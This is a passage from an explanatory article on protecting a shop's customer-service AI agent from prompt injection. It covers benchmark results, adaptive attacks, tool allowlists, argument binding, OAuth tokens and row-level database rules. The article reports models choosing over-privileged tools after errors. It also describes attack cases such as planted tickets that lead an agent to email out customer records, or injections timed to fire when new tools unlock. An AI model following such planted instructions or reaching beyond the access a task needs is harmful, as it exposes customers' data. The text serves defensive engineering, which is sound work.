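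The first agent had recognised the injection. In its reasoning, it described the text as social engineering and concluded that it should not act on the text but that passing it along was fine. The third agent therefore received the attacker's words unchanged. In a workflow with several agents, an agent that resists an injection protects the others only if it also removes the text or stops the process.

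PromptArmor tested its own workflow with the default guardrail settings, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the block fails or whether a larger model would have caught this text. OpenAI acknowledges that agents built with the tool are still vulnerable to injection. It recommends using human approval, structured outputs and recent models alongside the guardrails. PromptArmor objects that this leaves the problem to salespeople who build such workflows to save work and may never have heard of prompt injection.

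### What AgentDojo measures

To find out how often a defence fails, researchers need many attacks and a clear definition of success. AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, provides simulated environments with working tools. Each test combines an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text is placed in data the agent will read. A version for the shop might combine "where is my order?" with a ticket containing instructions to email out the customer list. After the run, a program checks the state of the environment to see whether the customer received an answer and whether the agent emailed out the list.

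This yields three measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. The other two are the shares of ordinary tasks the assistant completes with and without an attack. The completion rates matter because an assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless to the shop.

Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo on Qwen3-max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with six standard styles of attack:

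| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 55.2% | 21.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 64.2% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Spotlighting | 70.1% | 58.3% | 11.2% |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 60.1% | 44.3% | 9.2% |
| MELON | 61.4% | 52.1% | 8.3% |
| A general-purpose model prompted to remove suspicious text | 63.2% | 61.4% | 0.8% |

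DataSentinel more than halved successful attacks, but under attack the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks than it did with no defence. The filter in the last row did well in this test, but it let 60.3% of attacks succeed on AgentLAB, a benchmark of longer attacks spread over several records.

Some newer models score so well on older tests that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. Anthropic reports that its models have "saturated" most public benchmarks in this way, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own earlier injection tests for the same reason.

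### Attackers who adapt

The six styles of attack in that table are fixed in advance, but a real attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could change their approach. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, but most target prompt injection.

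In each of their attacks, the attacker writes candidate texts, tries them, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the candidates. In another, the attacking model learns from its scores. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting and sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a newer version of the training method described above, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four ordinary detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared the automated search with human participants, the search succeeded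 in 69% and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

The tests behind these numbers favoured the attacker. The researchers assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and the search could see each detector's confidence score. Someone who plants text in the shop's contact form sees neither the score nor the answer, but they can practise on their own copy of the detector if the shop uses one that anyone can download. The researchers also warn against comparing the defences with one another, because the test conditions varied. They still see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop simple attacks.

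### Results for the 2026 models

Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions for attacking AI systems, supplied the attacks for the most informative recent tests. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, covering 28 scenarios such as stealing private data or making unwanted payments. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with other models. OpenAI used a different set of 1,810 attacks.

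| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, set of 1,130 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, set of 1,130 | up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, set of 1,130 | up to 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, set of 1,810 | up to 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, set of 1,810 | up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | average per query | 0.21% |
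| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, direct | average per query | 0.01% |

The results for Opus 5 and Astra come from different Gray Swan tests, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, appears in both tests and did noticeably worse on OpenAI's. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public interfaces, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

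The GPT-Red results warrant more caution because OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red. The ranking of models can also depend on who wrote the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that two other GPT-5.6 variants, Terra and Luna, resisted GPT-Red's indirect attacks slightly better than Sol did. On Anthropic's Gray Swan set, they were less resistant than Sol.

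Gray Swan's attacks are better evidence because they come from outside the two companies, but they are still a fixed collection that nobody rewrote after seeing how Astra or Opus 5 responded. Anthropic ran separate tests with adaptive attackers on coding, computer use and web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the model will encounter, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

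### One per cent, a hundred times

A low rate per attempt protects the shop only if attackers make few attempts. PYMNTS reports a success rate of 1% for Anthropic's defences against an adaptive attacker combining several known techniques. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. At 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, 100 attempts give about 18% and 1,000 give about 86%. A short script can submit a contact form 1,000 times, and if the assistant uses the service account, one success may give the attacker access to all 200,000 records.

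Independence means that every attempt has the same chance of success and the result of one does not help predict the next. Published results can be used to check this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an older model, and VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. The fourth column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

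| Model | 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row, probably because an average hides large differences between situations. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, not the 63% the formula predicts, because repeated attempts never work in the safe half.

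The formula can also underestimate the shop's risk. An attacker who learns from failures raises the chance of success with each attempt, as in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues. Once a wording has worked, the attacker can reuse it in other conversations, where its chance of success is likely to be far above 1%.

### Falling rates and no guarantee

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and David C's argument about the missing boundary between instructions and data supports the same conclusion. But measured attack success rates have fallen quickly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, in browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against the later Opus 4.8. Safeguards reduced the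 rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%.

These findings are compatible. The argument that injection will persist is about whether prevention can be guaranteed, and a falling success rate doesn't guarantee it. The difference between 20% and 2% still matters to a shop choosing a model, because at the lower rate fewer attacks succeed and attackers have to work harder. But a published rate may not apply to the shop's own assistant. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, yet in the graphical interface 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, and 57.1% with safeguards.

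Most of these tests also involve an honest user and a hostile document. OpenAI's direct test, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, is closer to the shop's situation. Astra's failure rate on it was only 0.01%. But customer 1041 may not need to override anything. If the shop's rules allow a refund for a lost parcel, the customer can falsely say that the parcel never arrived, and a model that follows the rules perfectly will propose the refund.

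## How does a tool allowlist work, and how many attacks does it stop?

An injected instruction can't affect a customer record until the model turns it into a tool call and the execution layer runs that call. A tool allowlist can block the call, even after the model and the filters have failed. But companies use the word "allowlist" for three measures, and two of them still rely on the model.

### Telling, hiding and refusing

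Suppose the shop wants the assistant to use only `get_profile`, `list_orders`, `get_ticket` and `reply` for delivery questions. It can write this rule in the system prompt, or leave the other four tools out of the descriptions it sends to the model. It can also program the execution layer to refuse calls to those four tools.

The rule in the system prompt is only more text in the model's input, so an injection that leads the model to ignore the shop's other rules can lead it to ignore this one too.

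Hiding the descriptions works better, because a model rarely calls a function that appears nowhere in its input. But an attacker who has learned the tool names through the kind of reconnaissance Amit describes can write a complete call to `send_email` into a ticket. If the model makes that call and the execution layer still accepts `send_email`, the call runs, even though the shop never described the tool to the model. Hiding unused tools is still sensible, since it shortens the input and prevents some accidental calls.

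Only the refusal in the execution layer still works once the model has started to follow the attacker. Willison, like David C, assumes that an attacker whose text reaches the model controls its tool calls. Under that assumption, the first two measures give no protection, but the execution layer still refuses `send_email` however often the attacker makes the model propose it.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that a second language model that decides which tool calls to refuse is a weak foundation for other defences. A model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden calls leaves 1% for an attacker to find, and nobody can prove that it will always apply the rule. The paper contrasts this with the hardware feature that prevents a processor from running anything stored in a region marked as data, which other defences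 can build on because it works every time.

### The check at every call

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a list of this kind in a product from Metere's own company, Enclawed, which wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail tools through MCP. In that protocol, the software that connects to a server receives a list of the server's tools and typically passes all of them to the model, including any that can delete every message.

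Enclawed's software keeps its own closed list of tools for each server. It checks the list at every call, before it sends anything over the network, and it can't call a server that has no list. Neither the server's announcements nor the model's requests can add a tool to the list. The software also rechecks the server's approval at each call, so one successful check does not open the connection indefinitely.

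The shop needs only a few lines for its own version:

```
ALLOWED = {"get_profile", "list_orders", "get_ticket", "reply"}

function handle(call):
    if call.name not in ALLOWED:
        log("refused", call.name)
        return error("tool not available")
    if not valid_arguments(call):
        return error("invalid arguments")
    return run(call)
```

A developer sets `ALLOWED` in the program, where nothing in the conversation can change it. The function compares tool names exactly and rejects any that aren't in `ALLOWED`, including those of tools the shop adds later and forgets to review. The model receives the error as a tool result, so it can tell the customer that it can't help with that request.

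Metere tested the exact comparison by having a small language model invent tool names that might get past it. The model produced 27,025 different names, with added spaces, lookalike letters, small misspellings, or a second command attached to an allowed name. The software refused all of them and sent nothing over the network. This result was expected, because an exact comparison rejects every string that differs from the listed ones, so the test mainly shows that the program has no bug that lets an altered name through. It does not cover an attacker who uses an allowed tool for the wrong purpose, which Metere places outside the design's scope.

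The check also protects only the calls that pass through it, so every call must pass through it. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. It is hard to meet when an agent operates a browser with clicks and keystrokes, because a click has no tool name to compare with the allowlist. The shop's tools have names, but if its search field reaches the customer database by a separate route, that route needs the same check.

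Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) apply the same separation more broadly in *Agentao*. In their software for running agents, the model proposes actions and the host application authorises them, whether the tool is local, a plugin or a remote service. They don't claim a formal guarantee of safety and point out that the tools themselves still have to be secure.

### Who chooses the list, and when

The simplest allowlist is fixed. A developer writes it once, and it applies to every conversation. It tends to be long because it has to cover every request the shop wants to handle. If the assistant can give refunds, an injection can propose one even in a conversation about a delivery date.

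The shop can shorten the allowlist by keeping a separate one for each type of request, such as delivery or refunds. Its software classifies each conversation and loads the tools for that type. If the model opens a hostile ticket while answering a delivery question, the ticket can't trigger a refund. This does less to stop customer 1041, who can get access to `issue_refund` by asking for a refund. Separate lists still help if none of them combines tools that are dangerous together, such as `search_customers` and `send_email`.

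The sorting software can make mistakes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a classifier that decides whether a customer's message is on topic. It makes one decision for the whole message, so a customer can get a forbidden request through by attaching it to a legitimate one. The same trick could work on an intent classifier, but the execution layer would still refuse any tool outside the chosen category.

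The third option is to have a model choose an allowlist for each task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark and tests this option, which it calls Tool Filter. The model first reads only the user's request and selects the tools it expects to need, and software disables the rest. For "where is my order?", the shop's model might select `list_orders` and `reply`. If it then reads a hostile order note, the note can't re-enable `send_email`.

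Tool Filter can leave this choice to a model because the model makes it before reading any outsider's text. This assumes the user is honest, but customer 1041 can ask for something that requires `search_customers`. The shop should therefore let the model choose only from a list that a developer has approved.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter version called plan-then-execute, in which the model also fixes the sequence of calls in advance. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a third call, although it can change what the email says. The pattern also doesn't prevent injections in the user's own request.

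### When the customer changes the subject

Customers often ask for several things in one conversation, so a list chosen at the start may soon lack a tool the agent needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent allowed to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. The software can clear the conversation and choose a new list, but the agent then loses what it has learned. If the software keeps the conversation, it has to widen the agent's permissions while untrusted text is still in the model's input.

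An attacker can exploit the second choice. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an injection could tell the model to wait until the user requests a task that unlocks the right tools. In the shop, a hostile ticket could enter the conversation during a delivery question and take effect ten minutes later, when customer 1041 asks for a refund and the software adds `issue_refund`. AgentDojo did not include these attacks, so its results don't show how often they work.

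The shop could reduce this risk by removing old tool results from the model's input before adding a tool. The assistant might then have to look up the same order twice, but the delay is unlikely to bother the customer much. But the shop would have to remove the ticket that contained the hostile text, and the assistant may need that ticket to handle a new request about the same complaint.

### What Tool Filter stopped in 2024

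When Debenedetti and colleagues tested Tool Filter with GPT-4o, 7.5% of attacks succeeded. In a separate experiment with no added defence, most versions of their main attack text succeeded 45% to 48% of the time against the same model. The success rate halved when the text addressed the model or the user by the wrong name.

Tool Filter did well partly because many of the benchmark's tasks only require the agent to read something, such as a set of emails, while the attacker wants it to send or change something. In these cases, an allowlist of read-only tools prevents the attack without affecting the task.

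In 17% of the paper's test cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also sufficient for the attack, so even a perfect choice of tools would not block it. The proportion is probably higher in customer service, where almost every conversation needs one tool to read a record and another to send text to the customer. An attacker in the chat may need only those two.

Tool Filter also fails when the model can't know in advance which tools it will need. If customer 1041 asks whether anyone has dealt with their complaint, the model might select `get_ticket` and `reply`. It learns only after opening the ticket that the complaint is about a missing parcel and that it also needs `list_orders`. The filter then prevents the assistant from giving a full answer, even though there was no attack.

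### The 2026 re-run

Li and colleagues tested Tool Filter again with newer models and three further benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Where the attacker's text is | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Tool Filter | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, Tool Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | data the agent reads | 21.2% | 1.5% | 66.3% | 48.3% |
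| MCPTox | tool descriptions | 38.1% | 10.1% | 67.2% | 49.2% |
| ASB | data the agent reads or its stored memory | 40.2% | 15.2% | 71.5% | 50.1% |
| AgentLAB | several records, read one after another | 76.3% | 40.4% | 62.4% | 45.3% |

Tool Filter prevented about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on AgentDojo, but only 47% on AgentLAB. With Llama 3.3 70B, it also prevented a larger share on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate fell from 15.5% to 2.1%, than on AgentLAB, where it fell from 82.1% to 45.4%.

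AgentLAB's attacks are harder to stop because each one spreads its justification for the harmful step over several records. The agent makes a series of legitimate calls, and by the time it reaches the harmful step, that step looks like a necessary part of the task. Longer tasks also tend to need more tools, so the attacker probably has more tools to exploit. IPIGuard, another defence that controls which tools an agent calls and in what order, let 45.4% of these attacks through. Li and colleagues conclude that such controls do not adequately cover long attacks or attacks that change only the arguments of a call. Tool Filter still did better on AgentLAB than the model that removed suspicious text, which let 60.3% through.

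Agents completed far fewer tasks with the filter on all four benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the filter lowered Qwen3-max's completion rate by 18 percentage points when nobody was attacking it, a loss of more than a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. Under attack, the filter lowered the rate by less, from 55.2% to 46.2%, because attacks had already disrupted some of the unprotected agent's tasks.

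Li and colleagues found a similar drawback in their own system, which can add a missing permission during a task after a separate model reviews it. With this step switched off, an agent using Llama 3.3 70B completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, down from 44.3%. An agent with no defence completed 40.1%. A list that can't grow may therefore interfere with customers' requests more than the attacks do.

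None of the paper's four models, which include Qwen3-max and Llama 3.3 70B, is a frontier model in October 2026. The best current models follow far fewer injections and may also be better at predicting which tools they need, so the percentages can't be applied directly to an assistant built on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The 1.5% also isn't directly comparable with the 7.5% from 2024, because it is an average over six styles of attack, while the 2024 test used only the strongest.

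A list that a developer writes for the shop would have a different drawback. The assistant would be unable to do anything the developer had left out, though the common requests should all work because the developer knows what the assistant is for.

### Models that choose stronger tools than they need

Tool Filter relies on a model to choose only the tools it needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested a related choice without an attacker. In each of their 544 simulated scenarios, any of six tools could complete the task. Three had narrow permissions, and three had broader ones, such as administrator rights or access to more data than the task required.

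The simulation also made narrow tools fail with temporary problems, such as a connection error. The model then had up to five turns to try again, switch to another narrow tool, or use a broader one. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a broader tool before trying all three narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in another 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

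This way of counting is strict, because trying a different kind of tool is often reasonable after two have failed, and the model was not told that the errors were temporary by design. But the same behaviour could expose data in the shop even without an attack. If `get_profile` times out while the assistant is looking up customer 1041's address, the model might call `search_customers` with the customer's surname instead. It would then have the details of every customer with that name in its input.

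Yang and colleagues used the system prompt to tell three Qwen models to prefer narrow tools and to retry them before using broader ones. The models chose over-privileged tools less often, but the instructions became less effective as the narrow tools kept failing.

General safety training was even less reliable. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to use the weakest sufficient tool for harmless ones. Training aimed directly at this problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%. If the execution layer blocks `search_customers`, the model can't use it, regardless of its training.

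### Choosing only from fixed actions

The strictest kind of allowlist limits the model to actions that a developer has prepared. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern. The model turns the customer's message into one of these actions, ordinary software carries it out, and the result never goes back to the model. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or send them to the settings page for their password or payment details.

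If customer 1041 asked the shop's assistant "where is my order?", the model would choose an action called "show latest order". The software would take the customer number from the login, fetch the order and display it in the chat window. If the customer asked about the complaint that contains the attacker's text, the software would display the ticket without passing it to the model. The customer would see the planted instruction as a strange paragraph, and the assistant would not act on it.

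A model that writes no text of its own also can't promise customer 1041 an unapproved discount, a problem that neither an ordinary allowlist nor a data scope can prevent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat such embarrassing replies as a main risk in their case study of a furniture shop's chatbot. They describe a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets the chatbot to write something ridiculous or insulting and then publishes it.

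For the furniture shop, they propose a list of requests that an honest customer might make. The software converts each listed request and the incoming message into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then compares them using cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The score is close to 1 when the texts have a similar meaning. If the best match is close enough, the software runs the listed request and sends the result to the customer. Otherwise it refuses.

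An attacker can still write a message that matches the wrong request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because all the requests on the list should be safe to run. Showing an order is safe, but putting refunds on the list doesn't make them safe. The shop would have to leave `issue_refund` off the list or let ordinary software decide whether the customer qualifies.

This pattern limits the assistant to requests somebody has anticipated. If a customer asks "will it arrive before I leave on Friday?", the software can show the delivery date, but the model can't read the date and answer the question. The assistant may also refuse an unusually worded request even though the shop offers what the customer wants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that, for an assistant that manages files, the pattern loses most of the benefit of using a language model.

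One proposed compromise is context minimisation. The software removes the customer's message after the model has chosen an action, so the model sees only the cleaned-up request and its result when it writes the answer. If a customer asks for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to give a large discount, that instruction can't influence the answer because the software has already removed it.

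This works well when the company wrote the data itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely assume this for the furniture shop, and they exclude product reviews from what the chatbot reads. But the online shop's orders and tickets contain text from customers, so an instruction in a delivery note could still reach the model after the software has removed the chat message.

### The shop without three of its tools

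The online shop could keep a conversational assistant and remove the three tools most useful to an attacker: `search_customers`, `change_email` and `send_email`. The following table shows the case where the execution layer refuses calls to these three tools and the other five can still read all 200,000 records.

| Attack | Tools it needs | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| A planted ticket has the assistant email the customer list to an outsider | `search_customers`, `send_email` | stopped |
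| Customer 1041 gets a list of everyone with a certain surname | `search_customers`, `reply` | stopped |
| A planted ticket has the assistant email customer 1041's orders to an outsider | `list_orders`, `send_email` | stopped |
| An attacker puts their own address on customer 2077's account and resets the password | `change_email` | stopped |
| Customer 1041 asks for customer 2077's profile by number | `get_profile`, `reply` | still works |
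| Customer 1041 falsely reports a lost parcel and gets a refund | `issue_refund` | still works |
| A planted ticket has the assistant give customer 1041 a fraudster's phone number | `get_ticket`, `reply` | still works |

The allowlist makes the first four attacks impossible through this assistant, even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions. It doesn't stop the other three, because they use tools that the shop needs for ordinary requests.

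Removing a tool also removes a service. Without `search_customers`, the assistant can't help someone who has forgotten which email address they registered with. This is a small loss in a chat that requires a login, since customer 1041 has already found the account. Without `change_email`, customers have to change their address on the settings page, which most of them can do themselves. Those who have lost access to their old mailbox will need an employee's help.

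Removing `send_email` affects more people, because customers often want a copy of an invoice. The shop could offer a download link in the chat, or replace the tool with a narrower one that takes an order number and emails the invoice only to the address on the account. With the narrower tool, customers could get invoices by email again, but instructions planted in a ticket would not be able to make the assistant use it to email an outside address.

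The shop also has to consider who will handle the requests its assistant no longer can. If employees handle them with their own assistant, with all eight tools, that assistant will read the same tickets and could leak data, as the employee's agent did in PipeLeak.

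## How can one conversation be limited to one customer's records?

Even after the shop removes `search_customers`, `change_email` and `send_email`, customer 1041 could get customer 2077's profile by asking for it, because `get_profile` accepts any customer number and the service account is allowed to read every record. To prevent this, the shop has to control whose data an allowed tool returns.

### Counting the records within reach

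With all eight tools, a single conversation can reach 200,000 customer records, and `search_customers` returns them in long lists. Removing that tool slows an attacker down but leaves every record within reach, because the attacker can have the model call `get_profile` for customer 1, customer 2 and so on. At one call per second, going through the whole database takes a little over two days. A cap on lookups would also slow the attacker without putting any record out of reach. A conversation can reach only one customer's records if the execution layer takes the customer number from the logged-in session and the model can't supply a different one.

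An action that returns only one record per call can still expose other customers' records if it doesn't check whose they are. Tenable found this with a travel agent it built in Copilot Studio. The researchers chose an action that fetches a single reservation, expecting each user to see only one at a time. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the model called the action three times and returned the credit card details stored with each reservation, which were all invented for the test.

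Web developers call this flaw broken object level authorization. A server with this flaw returns or changes a record without checking whether the person asking has a right to it. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes the API Security Top 10, a list of the most serious risks in the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. Auth0, which sells login software, points out that the flaw ranked first in both 2019 and 2023.

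A summary of the OWASP entry, *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, describes an attacker who changes `shop1` to `shop2` in a request and receives another shop's financial information. According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, the flaw is common because servers rely on the record IDs that the client program sends. In the online shop, the model supplies the ID, so customer 1041 doesn't need to edit a request by hand.

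The OWASP summary recommends checking the requester's rights on every request and taking IDs from the session instead of from the client. It also recommends random IDs. Random customer numbers would stop an attacker from finding valid numbers by counting up from 1, but they wouldn't protect a customer whose number the attacker has seen on an invoice.

### Taking the customer number from the session

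A Microsoft tutorial (2024) shows a naive tool that searches a user's transactions but lets the model fill in the user ID, so the user's message can influence which ID is used. Like OpenAI's guide, LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools*, a guide to a widely used agent framework, advises that the application set such values itself, but it gives security as a reason.

This is a form of argument binding, a rule that fixes where the value of a tool argument must come from. The shop's version could look like this:

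```
function get_profile(call, session):
    if session.customer_id is empty:
        return error("customer not verified")
    return crm.profile(customer = session.customer_id)

function get_ticket(call, session):
    if session.customer_id is empty:
        return error("customer not verified")
    return crm.ticket(customer = session.customer_id,
                      number = call.ticket_number)
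```

Here `call` contains what the model wrote, and `session` contains what the shop's server recorded at login. `get_profile` uses nothing from `call`, so even an injected request for customer 2077 returns customer 1041's profile. `get_ticket` needs a ticket number from the model, since customer 1041 may have several tickets. It searches only that customer's tickets, so a request for someone else's ticket returns nothing.

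The server has to look up the session itself, because a customer could edit a number that the shop's app sends.

Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* sets similar rules for developers who package actions (its word for tools) for Agentforce. An agent that serves employees runs actions under the identity of the employee who asked, but an agent that serves customers runs them under its own identity, so the action has to check what the customer may access. Salesforce doesn't allow packaged actions to accept record IDs, object names or field names that the user controls. In a customer-facing agent, every action that opens non-public data must also receive the `VerifiedCustomerId` variable, which the platform stores after verifying the customer's identity.

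In Salesforce's example, a customer asks a shopping agent about an order and gives the order number. The action first looks up the customer from the variable and returns an error if the variable is empty or matches nobody. It then fetches that customer's orders and picks out the one with that number. The developer has to link the input to the variable in the agent's settings, because the check would be useless if the customer could influence the value.

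Binding protects only the tools that use it. If a developer later adds a `list_returns` tool that takes a customer number as an ordinary argument, the assistant can again reach the returns of all 200,000 customers.

### Customers who have not logged in

Many people open a chat without logging in, so the session contains no customer number to bind. Ozil (2025), in *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification*, describes the check that Salesforce supplies for this situation:

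1. The agent asks for a username or an email address.
2. An action sends a one-time code to the customer by email.
3. The customer types the code into the chat, and a second action checks it.
4. If the code is right, the platform marks the customer as verified and stores the ID of the matching record.

Ozil's sample agent works for a fictional resort. Anyone can ask it about activities or the weather, but a filter blocks the actions for managing bookings until the customer is verified. The filter reads the stored result of the verification check, so typing "I have already been verified" has no effect. The booking action also takes the customer's ID from storage, so verified customers can book only for themselves.

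The code proves only that the person in the chat can read email sent to the address on the customer's account. Someone who has taken over customer 2077's mailbox passes the check, and so does an attacker who has put their own address on customer 2077's account. The second case is another reason not to give the assistant the `change_email` tool.

For less sensitive actions, Salesforce accepts an email address and a piece of private information about the customer. This check is quicker for the customer but easier to defeat. Postcodes and dates of birth often turn up in leaked data, so a recent order number would probably be a better choice. The shop could also show a customer verified this way only the status of that order.

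Companies also have to decide which requests need verification. In a Salesforce training course, a fictional company requires a one-time code before its agent discusses a support case but lets customers cancel an order without one. This seems to conflict with Salesforce's rules for packaged actions, which treat any action that changes records as private and require verification for it. If the shop copied the course and identified orders only by number, a stranger who had seen customer 2077's order number could cancel that order.

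The assistant should have no access to customer records until the user's identity is verified. It can still explain delivery times and return rules. It should also give the same answer whether or not an email address belongs to a customer, because otherwise an attacker could use the assistant to find out who the store's customers are.

Verification establishes who is asking, but not whether that customer's records are safe for the assistant to read. After customer 1041 enters the code, the assistant may open the ticket that an outsider filed under 1041's address. The text planted in that ticket can still steer the model, but the bound tools limit it to customer 1041's records.

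### A token for one customer

With argument binding, the service account can still read everything, and the shop relies on its own code to request the right record. An access token issued for customer 1041 removes that excess access. A token is a string that a program sends with each request to show what it may do. Companies often issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to their data without sharing their password.

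Shopify's MCP server for customer accounts uses OAuth. When a shopping assistant first needs a customer's data, its software sends the customer to log in. The software then receives an access token for that customer and sends it with each request to the server. The developer has to register the address customers return to after logging in and ask Shopify for access to protected customer data.

The login includes a safeguard called PKCE, which Shopify uses for programs that can't store a secret securely, such as phone apps. The program creates a random value before the login and must send it afterwards to get the token. Someone who intercepts the login's one-time authorisation code can't exchange it for the token without that value.

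A customer token gives access to only one customer's records, so the data interface rejects requests for any other customer's records even if a developer has forgotten to bind an argument. The execution layer should hold the token and add it after the model has proposed a call. If the token appeared in the model's input, an injection could make the model repeat it in a message.

### Why OAuth scopes are often too coarse

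An OAuth token also has scopes, which are named permissions. They specify less than the data scope discussed so far, because they usually name a kind of data but not whose it is. Shopify's sample configuration asks for `customer_read_customers` and `customer_read_orders`. This works in Shopify's system because the customer's login determines whose orders the token gives access to.

A service account is not tied to a single customer. Suppose the shop gives its service account a token that can only read orders. The assistant can no longer use the token to pay refunds or change addresses, but it can still read the orders of all 200,000 customers. An administrator who sees only "read orders" on the settings page could easily mistake this for a tight restriction.

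### Row-level rules in the database

If the CRM can't issue tokens for individual customers, the shop can place the limit in the database. A row-level rule, also called row-level security, attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies the condition to every query. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the shop could write:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
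  USING (customer_id =
         current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

The execution layer sets `app.customer_id` to 1041 from the session before it runs a query. A query for all orders then returns only customer 1041's. This catches mistakes in the tools' queries and is especially useful when the model writes its own SQL, since no developer has reviewed it.

Putting the same rule in the system prompt would be much weaker. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, reports that even strong models do poorly when permissions conflict or depend on a person's role. It points instead to systems that check a generated query against a policy before running it.

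A model that can run any SQL statement could get around the short rule above by changing `app.customer_id` to 2077 and then querying the table. The shop would have to prevent this, for example by giving the model's connection an identity that SQL commands can't change. Some database accounts also bypass row-level rules. In PostgreSQL, these include superusers and normally the table's owner, so the assistant must not connect as either.

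### Removing and masking fields

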